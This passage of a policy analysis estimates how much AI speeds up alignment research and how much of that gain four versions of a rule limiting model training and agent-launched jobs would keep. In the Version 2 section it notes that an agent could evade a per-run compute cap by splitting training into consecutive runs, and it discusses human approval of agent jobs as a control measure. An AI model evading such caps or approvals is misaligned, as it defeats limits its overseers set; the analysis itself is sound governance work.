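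The studies also measure different things. Some compare how long the same task takes with and without AI, some count what people finish each month, and some rely on people's own estimates of how much more valuable their work has become. METR (2026), the organisation behind RE-Bench, explains how far these measures can diverge. Suppose an academic spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. AI made the week's work 3.9 times as fast (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30), even if the website had little value.

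### Timed tasks

The lowest figure comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025). Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects, with AI randomly allowed or disallowed for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, an uplift of 0.84. The developers overestimated the speedup from AI by an average of 40 percentage points.

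METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. Their tasks took 18% less time with AI, an uplift of 1.22, but the confidence interval runs from 38% less time to 9% more. The 47 new developers' tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include an uplift of 1, which would mean no effect.

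METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed. Others found it hard to record their time because they worked on something else while an agent ran.

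Studying transcripts of ordinary work avoids having to persuade people to give up AI, but transcripts don't show how long the same work would have taken without it. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts from seven of its own technical staff, who used Claude Code in January 2026. It used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work in each transcript. Dividing this estimate by the time each person spent gave time-savings factors from about 1.5 to 13. The person with the highest factor ran at least 2.3 agents at once on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52.

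METR treats these savings as a soft upper limit on uplift. The transcripts leave out work people did without Claude Code, and the language model's estimates were usually longer than the staff's. The staff also used agents for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. In one person's sample, such tasks made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI.

### The company that asked for twice as much

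*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set engineers the goal of doubling their output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues check before adding them to the product. Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

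That rise includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they adopted it, then subtracted the change over the same months among developers at the company whose AI use stayed the same.

| Estimate | Pull requests relative to no AI, or to early 2025 for the raw rise |
|---|---|
| Raw rise to April 2026 | 2.09 |
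| Change within each developer, at April 2026 usage | 1.72 |
| The same, after removing changes that affected everyone in a given month | 1.46 |

He and colleagues take 1.46 as their main estimate. Two other statistical methods, which average over all the months since adoption and compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, give about 1.14 and 1.18. Neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think both are too low, because the methods attribute the steep rise of early 2026 to general changes over time rather than to AI.

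The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. But the developers chose when to adopt AI and how heavily to use it, so busy or enthusiastic people may account for part of the effect. The company also paid for unlimited AI tokens, so its gain is closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

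Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, where the effect was not statistically significant. Research code is often new and short-lived, so researchers may benefit more than people who maintain old products. But a researcher's code is only useful once it has produced a result, which a count of pull requests doesn't measure.

### From lines of code to finished software

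Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured what happens after that point in software development, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

The table gives the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

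| Stage of the work | Amount relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The measured gain depends on the output counted, and is 180% for commits but 30% for releases. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in four app marketplaces since mid-2025, but no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months.

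They explain the pattern with a production model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. Their data fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value this low means extra code is a poor replacement for human effort at later stages.

A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows how strong this limit is. If X is the amount of code and H is the human effort needed to turn it into a product, output is

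Y = (0.5 × X^−3 + 0.5 × H^−3)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. With X and H both at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output to 1.21, and unlimited code raises it only to 1.26. The equal weights are an assumption, but output would have a ceiling with any weights.

Releases are still an imperfect measure of research results. A release can contain one small fix or a year of new features. The GitHub data also largely exclude software that companies build for internal use, which includes most research code at AI developers.

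### What researchers say about themselves

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports the highest median estimate from researchers. In March 2026, the company polled 130 members of its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

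*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes the fourfold figure and points out that "four times as productive" has several possible meanings. The most demanding is that the company would be just as happy with staff who had no AI but did everything four times faster, including thinking and meetings. A weaker meaning is that last week's particular tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, which can be true even if many of them were worth doing only because AI made them quick.

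Redwood's low-confidence guess under the demanding definition is about 1.55. Its author also believes that well-informed Anthropic employees would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. The 1.55 is one person's judgement, not a measurement, but it is close to the 1.46 that He and colleagues estimated from records.

METR's survey suggests that the wording of the question explains part of the disagreement. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. Their median estimate was that AI made their tasks 3 times as fast, but when asked in three ways how much more value they produced with AI, they gave median estimates of 1.4 to 2 times as much. METR's own staff, who know how far developers misjudged their speed in the 2025 trial, gave lower estimates than any other group METR examined.

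The sample may over-represent people with strong views about AI, because only about 2% of those METR emailed replied. METR examined seven people who had answered 10 or more to at least two of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

An earlier Anthropic staff survey had more basic faults. Anthropic used it in a February 2026 risk report to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research with catastrophic results. In an external review, METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence about the model. The March poll had far more respondents but still relied on people's own estimates.

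Anthropic's judgement about its overall progress is weak evidence of how much AI assistants speed up research work. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic states that the model does not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration attributable to AI. For Mythos Preview, that threshold was a doubling of the pace of AI progress. A company's researchers could each be several times as productive without doubling its pace of progress, because progress also depends on computing power.

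Redwood Research offers a rough formula for this, in which L is the uplift in labour and C is the growth in computing power for experiments:

speed of research = L^0.55 × C^0.45

If labour speeds up fourfold and computing power stays the same, research goes about 2.15 times faster. Redwood assumes that research drives two thirds of AI progress and that larger training runs drive the rest, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times faster. Doubling overall progress would take a labour uplift of about 5.3. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic estimated that a doubling would take much more, roughly ten times the uplift it had observed. Under either estimate, labour could speed up fourfold without doubling overall progress.

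### Review, waiting and choosing

A researcher who writes code faster still has to check it, run it and decide what to try next. Checking became a problem at a company studied by He and colleagues, where the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share covered by automated reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%.

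Developers reversed no larger a share of changes than before, so the quality of the code did not obviously suffer. But someone usually has to notice a fault before a change is reversed, and a subtle error in an experiment can produce a believable wrong result without causing a crash. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck there too. When tested on past code, its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. If researchers check agents' work as thoroughly as their own, they keep less of the speed-up.

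Waiting for experiments also limits the gain, as it did in the Athanor campaign. In Redwood's formula, a labour uplift of 1.5 makes research only about 1.25 times faster if computing power stays the same. Redwood also considers exponents for labour between 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would make research 1.13 to 1.33 times faster.

AI can also shorten experiments. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small model. The average speedup rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how inefficient the original program is, so the gains would be much smaller on well-tuned research code.

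Research still depends largely on people to choose what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments from its researchers' sessions when the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and prompted models to suggest a next step for each. Another model, which was given the outcome of each session, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's choice had been good, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. An agent that chose its own next steps might therefore avoid some mistakes but replace many good decisions with worse ones.

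People also steer the work at OpenAI, where more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks mentioned earlier needed human intervention. OpenAI used an automated classifier to judge success and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. It does not report how long the interventions took, although the uplift depends on this. For a six-hour task, the speedup is twelvefold if a researcher spends half an hour guiding the agent and twofold if the guidance takes three hours.

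### Coding and experiments share one figure

A calculation for a frozen-model rule would ideally use separate uplifts for writing code, running experiments and the rest of research, but the available studies don't provide them. He et al. divide pull requests into features, bug fixes and maintenance, none of which corresponds to running an experiment. METR asked its survey respondents how they divide their time and how much they use AI for each activity, but it has not published an uplift for each one.

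Redwood guesses that AI assistants speed up research engineering alone by a factor of 1.75. In the earlier estimate, researchers spend 60% of their time on engineering, debugging and running experiments. If all of that work speeds up 1.75 times and the overall uplift is 1.55, the remaining 40% must speed up about 1.3 times, since 0.6 / 1.75 + 0.4 / 1.32 is roughly 1 / 1.55. The gap between 1.75 and 1.3 is plausible, but it depends on combining two guesses.

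Even good figures for each activity would be easy to combine wrongly. In an example from METR, a researcher spends four hours coding with an agent at four times the normal speed and four hours in meetings. That day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI, an uplift of 2.5. But if the four hours of coding were measured before AI arrived, the same speed-up would shorten the eight-hour day to five hours, an uplift of 1.6. The second method suits the earlier estimate of researchers' time, which predates coding agents.

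Without separate figures, the calculation must assume that AI speeds up training projects and fixed-model projects equally, and that researchers gain about as much as software developers. The first assumption could be wrong in either direction. If agents on training projects mostly wait for GPUs, AI may speed up those projects by a factor of 1.3 and fixed-model projects by 1.8. Using 1.5 for both would then overstate the loss from banning training. It would understate the loss if AI helps most with writing and debugging training code.

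The second assumption is harder to test. Researchers write new code more often than most developers do, which should increase their speedup from AI, but they also spend time interpreting ambiguous results, where AI may help less.

### A low, a middle and a high uplift

The table gives the three values for the calculation.

| Uplift | Source | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: 1.3 | Demirer and colleagues | Software releases by GitHub developers | Releases are not research results |
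| Middle: 1.5 | He and colleagues (1.46, rounded) | Pull requests per developer at one company | Developers chose when and how much to use AI |
| High: 4 | Anthropic's March 2026 poll | Research staff's estimates of their own output | Self-reported, and probably too high according to Anthropic |

The low value is the closest to a count of finished work. The middle value has the best combination of a long record, a comparison group and recent tools, and Redwood's guess of 1.55 modestly supports it. The high value is the only one that comes entirely from AI researchers. The three values exclude the 0.84 from early 2025 because it describes tools that developers have since replaced and shows no gain for a rule to preserve.

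All three values describe AI tools from April 2026 or earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since then, and when the data from He's company ended, pull requests were still rising as each developer used the tools more. The true uplift in late 2026 is therefore more likely above the middle value than below it, though slow reviews and scarce GPUs could limit it.

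## How much productivity would each version of the rule keep?

If AI makes researchers 1.5 times as productive, a ban on training (Version 4) would keep roughly 36% to 53% of that gain in alignment research, and the other three versions would probably keep at least 75%. If AI makes researchers four times as productive, Version 4 would keep 18% to 30%. These figures are original calculations that combine published inputs with assumptions, as are all retained gains, compute totals and costs below unless the text names a source.

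### The basic formula

Suppose a project takes ten hours without AI. A rule keeps AI out of three of those hours, and an assistant makes the other seven go four times as fast. Those seven hours shrink to 1.75, so the project takes 3 + 1.75 = 4.75 hours. The uplift is 10 / 4.75, or about 2.1.

If a share w of the labour must go on without AI, and AI speeds up the rest u times, then

uplift under the rule = 1 / (w + (1 − w) / u)

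Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when they can speed up only part of it. Subtracting 1 and dividing by u − 1 gives the retained gain, which simplifies to

retained gain = (1 − w) / (1 + w(u − 1))

In the example, the rule affects 30% of the labour (w = 0.3), the assistant makes work 4 times as fast (u = 4), and the retained gain is 37%. If the rule affected only 10% of the labour, the uplift under the rule would be 3.1 and the retained gain 69%. If w were 0.3 but the assistant made work only 1.5 times as fast, the uplift would be 1.3 and the retained gain 61%.

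The share w has to be measured in hours worked before AI arrived. With AI, the ten-hour project takes 4.75 hours, and the unaided work takes three of them, or 63%. Putting 63% into the formula would give an uplift of 1.4 instead of 2.1.

### Better assistants make the same ban more expensive

The unaided hours don't shrink when the assistant improves, so they make up a growing share of the remaining time. The uplift can't exceed 1/w, however fast the assistant is.

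| Share without AI | Uplift of 1.5 without the rule | Uplift of 4 | Uplift of 10 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 (keeps 86%) | 3.1 (69%) | 5.3 (47%) | 10 |
| 30% | 1.3 (61%) | 2.1 (37%) | 2.7 (19%) | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.2 (40%) | 1.6 (20%) | 1.8 (9%) | 2 |

Researchers under the rule still benefit from each better assistant, because their uplift rises along every row. But they fall further behind researchers who aren't bound by the rule. A rule that seems to reduce productivity only a little with today's assistants could therefore become hard to sustain, especially if it covers safety research in some places but not capability research elsewhere.

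*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a ceiling of the same kind, using an economic model that divides AI research into tasks AI can do and tasks only people can do. In the model, the human-only share falls as AI improves. Tadepalli estimates that each time the length of task AI can handle doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the remaining human-only work. Starting from a share of 30%, one doubling would leave 12% and raise the ceiling from 3.3 to about 8. The share of work covered by a legal ban doesn't shrink in this way, because that work stays off limits even after AI becomes able to do it.

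### When researchers can switch to other work

The formula assumes that research needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions. If a field needs three repaired models for every seven evaluations, faster evaluations help little until people finish the repairs.

At the opposite limit, fixed-model work can fully replace training work. Researchers would then drop their training projects, spend all their time on work that AI can speed up, and lose almost no productivity. This holds only if an extra audit of an existing model is worth as much as the training experiment it replaces.

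The cases in between depend on the elasticity of substitution from the previous section, written σ here, which is 0 for fixed proportions. If researchers divide their time in the most productive way, then

uplift under the rule = (w + (1 − w) × u^(σ − 1))^(1 / (σ − 1))

When σ is 0, this is the basic formula, and when σ is 1, it becomes u^(1 − w). The table shows the results when 30% of the labour must be done without AI.

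| Elasticity σ | Uplift of 1.5 without the rule | Uplift of 4 without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.30 (keeps 61%) | 2.11 (37%) |
| 0.61 | 1.32 (64%) | 2.43 (48%) |
| 1 | 1.33 (66%) | 2.64 (55%) |
| 2 | 1.35 (70%) | 3.10 (70%) |
| Unlimited (full replacement) | 1.50 (100%) | 4.00 (100%) |

Tadepalli's baseline for how well research tasks replace one another is 0.61, within a range from 0 to 0.83. This value is weak evidence about alignment research because Tadepalli took it from a model of automation across the whole economy, and such models rely largely on data about machines and workers.

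With today's modest uplifts, the elasticity hardly matters unless it is very high. It matters much more at an uplift of 4, where raising the elasticity from 0 to 0.61 adds 11 percentage points to the retained gain.

Alignment research is probably closer to fixed proportions than to full replacement. Auditors need deliberately flawed models to test their methods, and the flaws they find still need to be fixed. In the short run, though, a research group with a long list of untested models could switch to evaluation for a year and lose little. The calculations for the four versions use fixed proportions, so they estimate how much productivity a field would lose if it couldn't change its mix of work.

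### Version 1: almost everything except the successor

Version 1 (no successor) does not restrict work on small models. For a research group that never trains a successor, w is zero and the group keeps 100% of the productivity gain.

The rule would reduce productivity at the end of the process, when someone applies a successful method to the next assistant. If people had to do that step without AI help, and it took a tenth of all alignment labour, the rule would keep 86% of the productivity gain from a 1.5-fold uplift and 69% of the gain from a 4-fold uplift. The tenth is a guess, since no source measures how much labour goes into applying finished methods to new models.

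The result depends heavily on how broadly the rule defines "training a successor". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The other 90% went to experiments whose weights never directly entered a product. If Version 1 covers only the final run, most of that compute stays open to AI assistance. If it also covers every experiment meant to improve the next model, it could remove AI from most of the company's training work.

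If 28% to 66% of researchers' labour at AI developers is tied to training, as estimated earlier, a developer with an uplift of 1.5 would keep 26% to 63% of the gain under the broad definition. A developer with an uplift of 4 would keep 11% to 39%. Safety teams inside the company would face the same limits if their repairs were meant for the next model.

### Version 2: the compute in Athanor

A size cap matters only if research needs runs larger than the cap. Athanor is a useful test because it was far larger than most alignment experiments. Its jobs held GPUs for 3,086 hours. Zhou and colleagues don't name the GPU model, but its 80 gigabytes of fast memory suggest a chip similar to an H100, which can perform about 10^15 operations per second. If the chips averaged 40% of that speed, the whole campaign used

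3,086 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP

The table compares this total and its parts with two thresholds in MIRI's draft treaty.

| Work | Compute (FLOP) | Against the reporting threshold (10^22) | Against the post-training ban (10^23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long reinforcement-learning run of 68.5 GPU-hours | 1 × 10^20 | 1% | 0.1% |
| All training in the campaign | 2.6 × 10^21 | 26% | 2.6% |
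| The whole campaign, including evaluation and sampling | 4.4 × 10^21 | 44% | 4.4% |
| Training in a year of back-to-back campaigns | 2.2 × 10^23 | 22 times as much | 2.2 times as much |

The assumed 40% utilization is the weakest input. The whole campaign would have used about 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP at 20% utilization and 1.1 × 10^22 at 100%, which is just above the reporting threshold but far below the ban threshold. Reinforcement learning usually runs well below full utilization because the GPUs spend much of their time generating answers one token at a time.

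Whether the rule caps each run or a year's total matters more than the exact speed. A cap of 10^22 FLOP per run would not have affected Athanor. The same cap on a laboratory's total training for a year would allow fewer than four such campaigns, while the team's 32 GPUs could complete about 84 in that time.

A per-run cap would have to be about a thousand times lower to affect this kind of research. At 10^19 FLOP, each run could use about seven GPU-hours. That would rule out the initial fine-tuning runs, which took 51 to 68 GPU-hours each and which the rest of the campaign depended on, but it would still allow the half-hour runs in Chen and colleagues' August study. An agent could try to avoid the cap by saving the model after seven GPU-hours and continuing in a second run. One Athanor agent already did its reinforcement learning in five rounds, each starting from an earlier result.

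A cap of 10^22 FLOP per run could prevent some pretraining tests. If those tests make up at most 5% of alignment labour, Version 2 would keep at least 93% of an uplift of 1.5 and 83% of an uplift of 4. The 5% is an assumption based on how rarely academic safety research involves runs of that size.

The loss could be larger for research on the strongest models. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe a case in which progress depends on how many experiments a company can run near the size of its best model. If small experiments predict large ones, the company can run more experiments with the same computing power. For example, if a run one thousandth the size provides the same information, it can run a thousand times as many. Under a size cap, researchers would depend on such predictions, which the scaling-law studies described earlier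 found unreliable for particular abilities and behaviours.

### Version 3: 42 hours of pressing the button

The Athanor agents started 500 jobs. If a person took five minutes to check each request and start the job, the launches would take about 42 hours. This is an upper estimate at that pace, because some jobs, such as those that prepared data, didn't train anything, and Zhou and colleagues don't say how many.

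At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, the launches would cost about $4,200. That is roughly four times the cost of the agents' inference and would raise the campaign's total cost by about a third.

The formula takes the 42 hours of launching as a share of the labour people would have needed without AI. If a person would have spent four hours on each job, including planning, coding and analysis, the campaign would have taken 2,000 hours of human work, and launching would be about 2% of that. Version 3 would then keep 97% of an uplift of 1.5 and 92% of an uplift of 4.

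Five minutes is enough to check that a job looks normal but probably not to understand new training code. At half an hour per job, launches would take 250 of the assumed 2,000 hours, or 12.5%. The retained gain would fall to 82% at an uplift of 1.5 and 64% at an uplift of 4. If the rule kept AI out of everything involved in organising and watching experiments, the share of time affected could reach 18%, the earlier estimate for researchers. The rule would then keep 75% of the gain at an uplift of 1.5 and 53% at an uplift of 4.

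Approving jobs in groups would take less time. At five minutes per group, approving fifty groups of ten jobs would take about four hours. But this works only if the agents know in advance what they want to run. In Athanor, they often chose the next job after seeing the last result, and 26 of the 500 jobs failed, mostly because of errors in the agents' own programs. A corrected program would need a new approval.

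#### The delay outside office hours

The labour cost doesn't include waiting time, which could be the larger problem. The campaign lasted 104 hours, as long as from 9 a.m. Monday to 5 p.m. Friday. That period contains only 40 office hours, so one person doing nothing else would not quite finish all 500 launches.

A request that arrives at a random moment in the week would wait an average of 15 hours for the office to open. Many requests would wait only until the next morning, but one made on Friday evening would wait more than 60 hours.

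At Athanor's median times for a reinforcement-learning job and a full evaluation, an agent running a chain of experiments, where each result determines the next job, needs about two hours per round. Working day and night, it could complete about 83 rounds a week. If a person had to start each job and did so only in office hours, the agent would get four launches a day, or 20 a week. Its research would advance at about a quarter of the speed, even though people would do hardly any extra work.

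Such a delay could have held up the fix that one Athanor agent found for its model's repetition. The agent was training with the fix by hour 13, which would be about 10 p.m. in a campaign that began at 9 a.m. The new run would then have had to wait 11 hours for someone to start it. The other three agents adopted the fix between hours 16 and 18.4, which would also have been during the night.

The agents could recover some of this time by submitting their longest jobs just before the office closed, preparing several independent experiments at once, and using the night for evaluation and sampling, which don't need a human to launch them. If they did none of this and all 32 GPUs sat idle for the four nights, the wasted rental would be about $7,100. Paying someone $100 an hour to cover those nights would cost $6,400, so a well-funded group would probably hire night staff. A small academic group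 might accept the delay.

### Version 4: a ban on training

The earlier survey estimates suggest that the lenient form of Version 4 would affect 37% to 47% of alignment research and the strict form 43% to 54%. Because the rule covers whole projects, these shares can stand in for w.

Under the lenient form, an uplift of 1.5 would fall to between 1.21 and 1.27, which keeps 43% to 53% of the gain. Under the strict form, it would fall to between 1.18 and 1.23, which keeps 36% to 47%. The ranges overlap because the differences between the surveys are larger than the effect of the exception for small analysis tools.

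With an uplift of 4, researchers would be 1.5 to 1.9 times as productive as without AI. That is a larger benefit than unrestricted AI gives at an uplift of 1.5, but only 18% to 30% of the gain possible at an uplift of 4.

These results are sensitive to three further assumptions.

The survey shares count papers and other outputs rather than hours, and they probably understate how much labour goes into training projects. If those projects took 70% of the field's labour, Version 4 would keep only 22% of the productivity gain from an uplift of 1.5.

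The calculation also assumes that AI speeds up both kinds of project equally. Suppose training-dependent projects take 45% of the labour, and AI speeds them up by a factor of 1.3 and fixed-model projects by a factor of 1.8, as in the previous section's example. Version 4 would then keep 61% of the gain, compared with 45% if both factors were 1.5. If the factors were reversed, it would keep 30%. The difference between the two factors affects the result more than the choice between the strict and lenient forms.

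Finally, researchers may be able to change their mix of work. With Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61, the overall range for Version 4 would rise from 36–53% to 39–56% at an uplift of 1.5, and from 18–30% to 24–40% at an uplift of 4.

Individual research groups could also be far from this average. A group that only evaluates published models would keep its whole gain. A group whose projects resembled the benchmark tasks, 90% of which require training, would keep about 7% of the gain from a 1.5x uplift.

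### The ranges side by side

The first figure in each range uses the highest unaided share in the second column, and the other figure uses the lowest. Both figures assume fixed proportions and an equal uplift for all kinds of work.

| Version | Labour without AI | Kept at an uplift of 1.3 | Kept at 1.5 | Kept at 4 | Input that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no successor), narrow definition | 0–10% (assumed) | 87–100% | 86–100% | 69–100% | What counts as training a successor |
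| 2 (size cap), 10^22 FLOP per run | 0–5% (assumed) | 94–100% | 93–100% | 83–100% | Whether the cap applies per run or to a total |
| 3 (human launch), labour only | 2–18% | 78–97% | 75–97% | 53–92% | Minutes per approval |
| 4 (no training), lenient | 37–47% | 46–57% | 43–53% | 22–30% | Share of alignment work that needs training |
| 4 (no training), strict | 43–54% | 40–50% | 36–47% | 18–25% | Share of alignment work that needs training |

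The difference between Version 4 and the first two versions would remain large under most changes in the assumptions. The order of Versions 1 and 2 depends on two guesses, so it could change. Version 3 could be worse than its row shows, because the row leaves out delays. A group that could launch runs only in office hours might keep nearly all its gain in output per hour of human labour but lose most of its gain in speed.

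### Comparison with published models

The published models describe the same kind of bottleneck, though they don't calculate the effect of a frozen-model rule. Cunningham and colleagues consider AI progress that depends on two algorithms, only one of which AI can improve. If both algorithms are necessary and the total compute is the sum of what each uses, faster progress on one speeds up overall progress only until the other accounts for most of the compute. The arithmetic is the same as in the basic formula, with compute in place of hours.

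They also point out that research output rises less than the uplift on human tasks, because labour is only one of the inputs to research. A rule therefore keeps a slightly higher percentage of the gain, but the gain itself is smaller. At an uplift of 4, Redwood Research's formula gives a research speed-up of about 2.1 times without a rule and 1.5 times with a rule that keeps AI out of 30% of the labour. That rule would keep 44% of the gain in research speed, compared with 37% of the gain in labour productivity.

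How strongly a shortage of GPUs limits research is still unsettled. Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour at four AI developers from 2014 to 2024. When they measured compute as a simple total, the estimate was 2.58, which means that researchers can largely make up for scarce GPUs by choosing experiments more carefully. When they adjusted for the growing size of the best models, it was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In that case extra labour is useless without more large experiments, so a rule that slows the labour would reduce productivity little, because AI assistance would have brought little benefit.

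The data can't show which estimate is right. They include only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had to estimate many of the wages, and they assumed that research compute was always one third of training compute. A constant error in that ratio would not affect the elasticity, but a change in the ratio over time could make both estimates wrong. Whitfill and Wu also measured how well compute replaces labour, not how well fixed-model research replaces training research.

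Compute in Tadepalli's model is the inference that runs automated researchers, and the model leaves out experiments and training runs. It still gives one reason to want a rule like Version 4. Without growth in chips or staff, AI progress in the model can keep accelerating only if the human-only share of research keeps shrinking fast enough. A ban that reserved a fixed share of capability research for humans would therefore eventually stop the acceleration, however efficient the AI researchers became.

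Cunningham and colleagues' calibration allows a rough estimate of how much such a ban would weaken the feedback. In their model, a self-sustaining acceleration requires research productivity to rise by at least 15% for each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They calculate that a fourfold uplift over the last 16 points would be about 9% per point, and they consider fourfold very likely too high. If Version 4 applied to capability research at AI developers, where projects that need training take an estimated 38% to 88% of the labour, the fourfold uplift would fall to a factor of between 1.1 and 1.9, and the gain per point to between about 0.6% and 4%. The ban would also remove more than half of the benefit that safety teams at the same companies get from AI, unless their projects needed much less training than their colleagues' projects.
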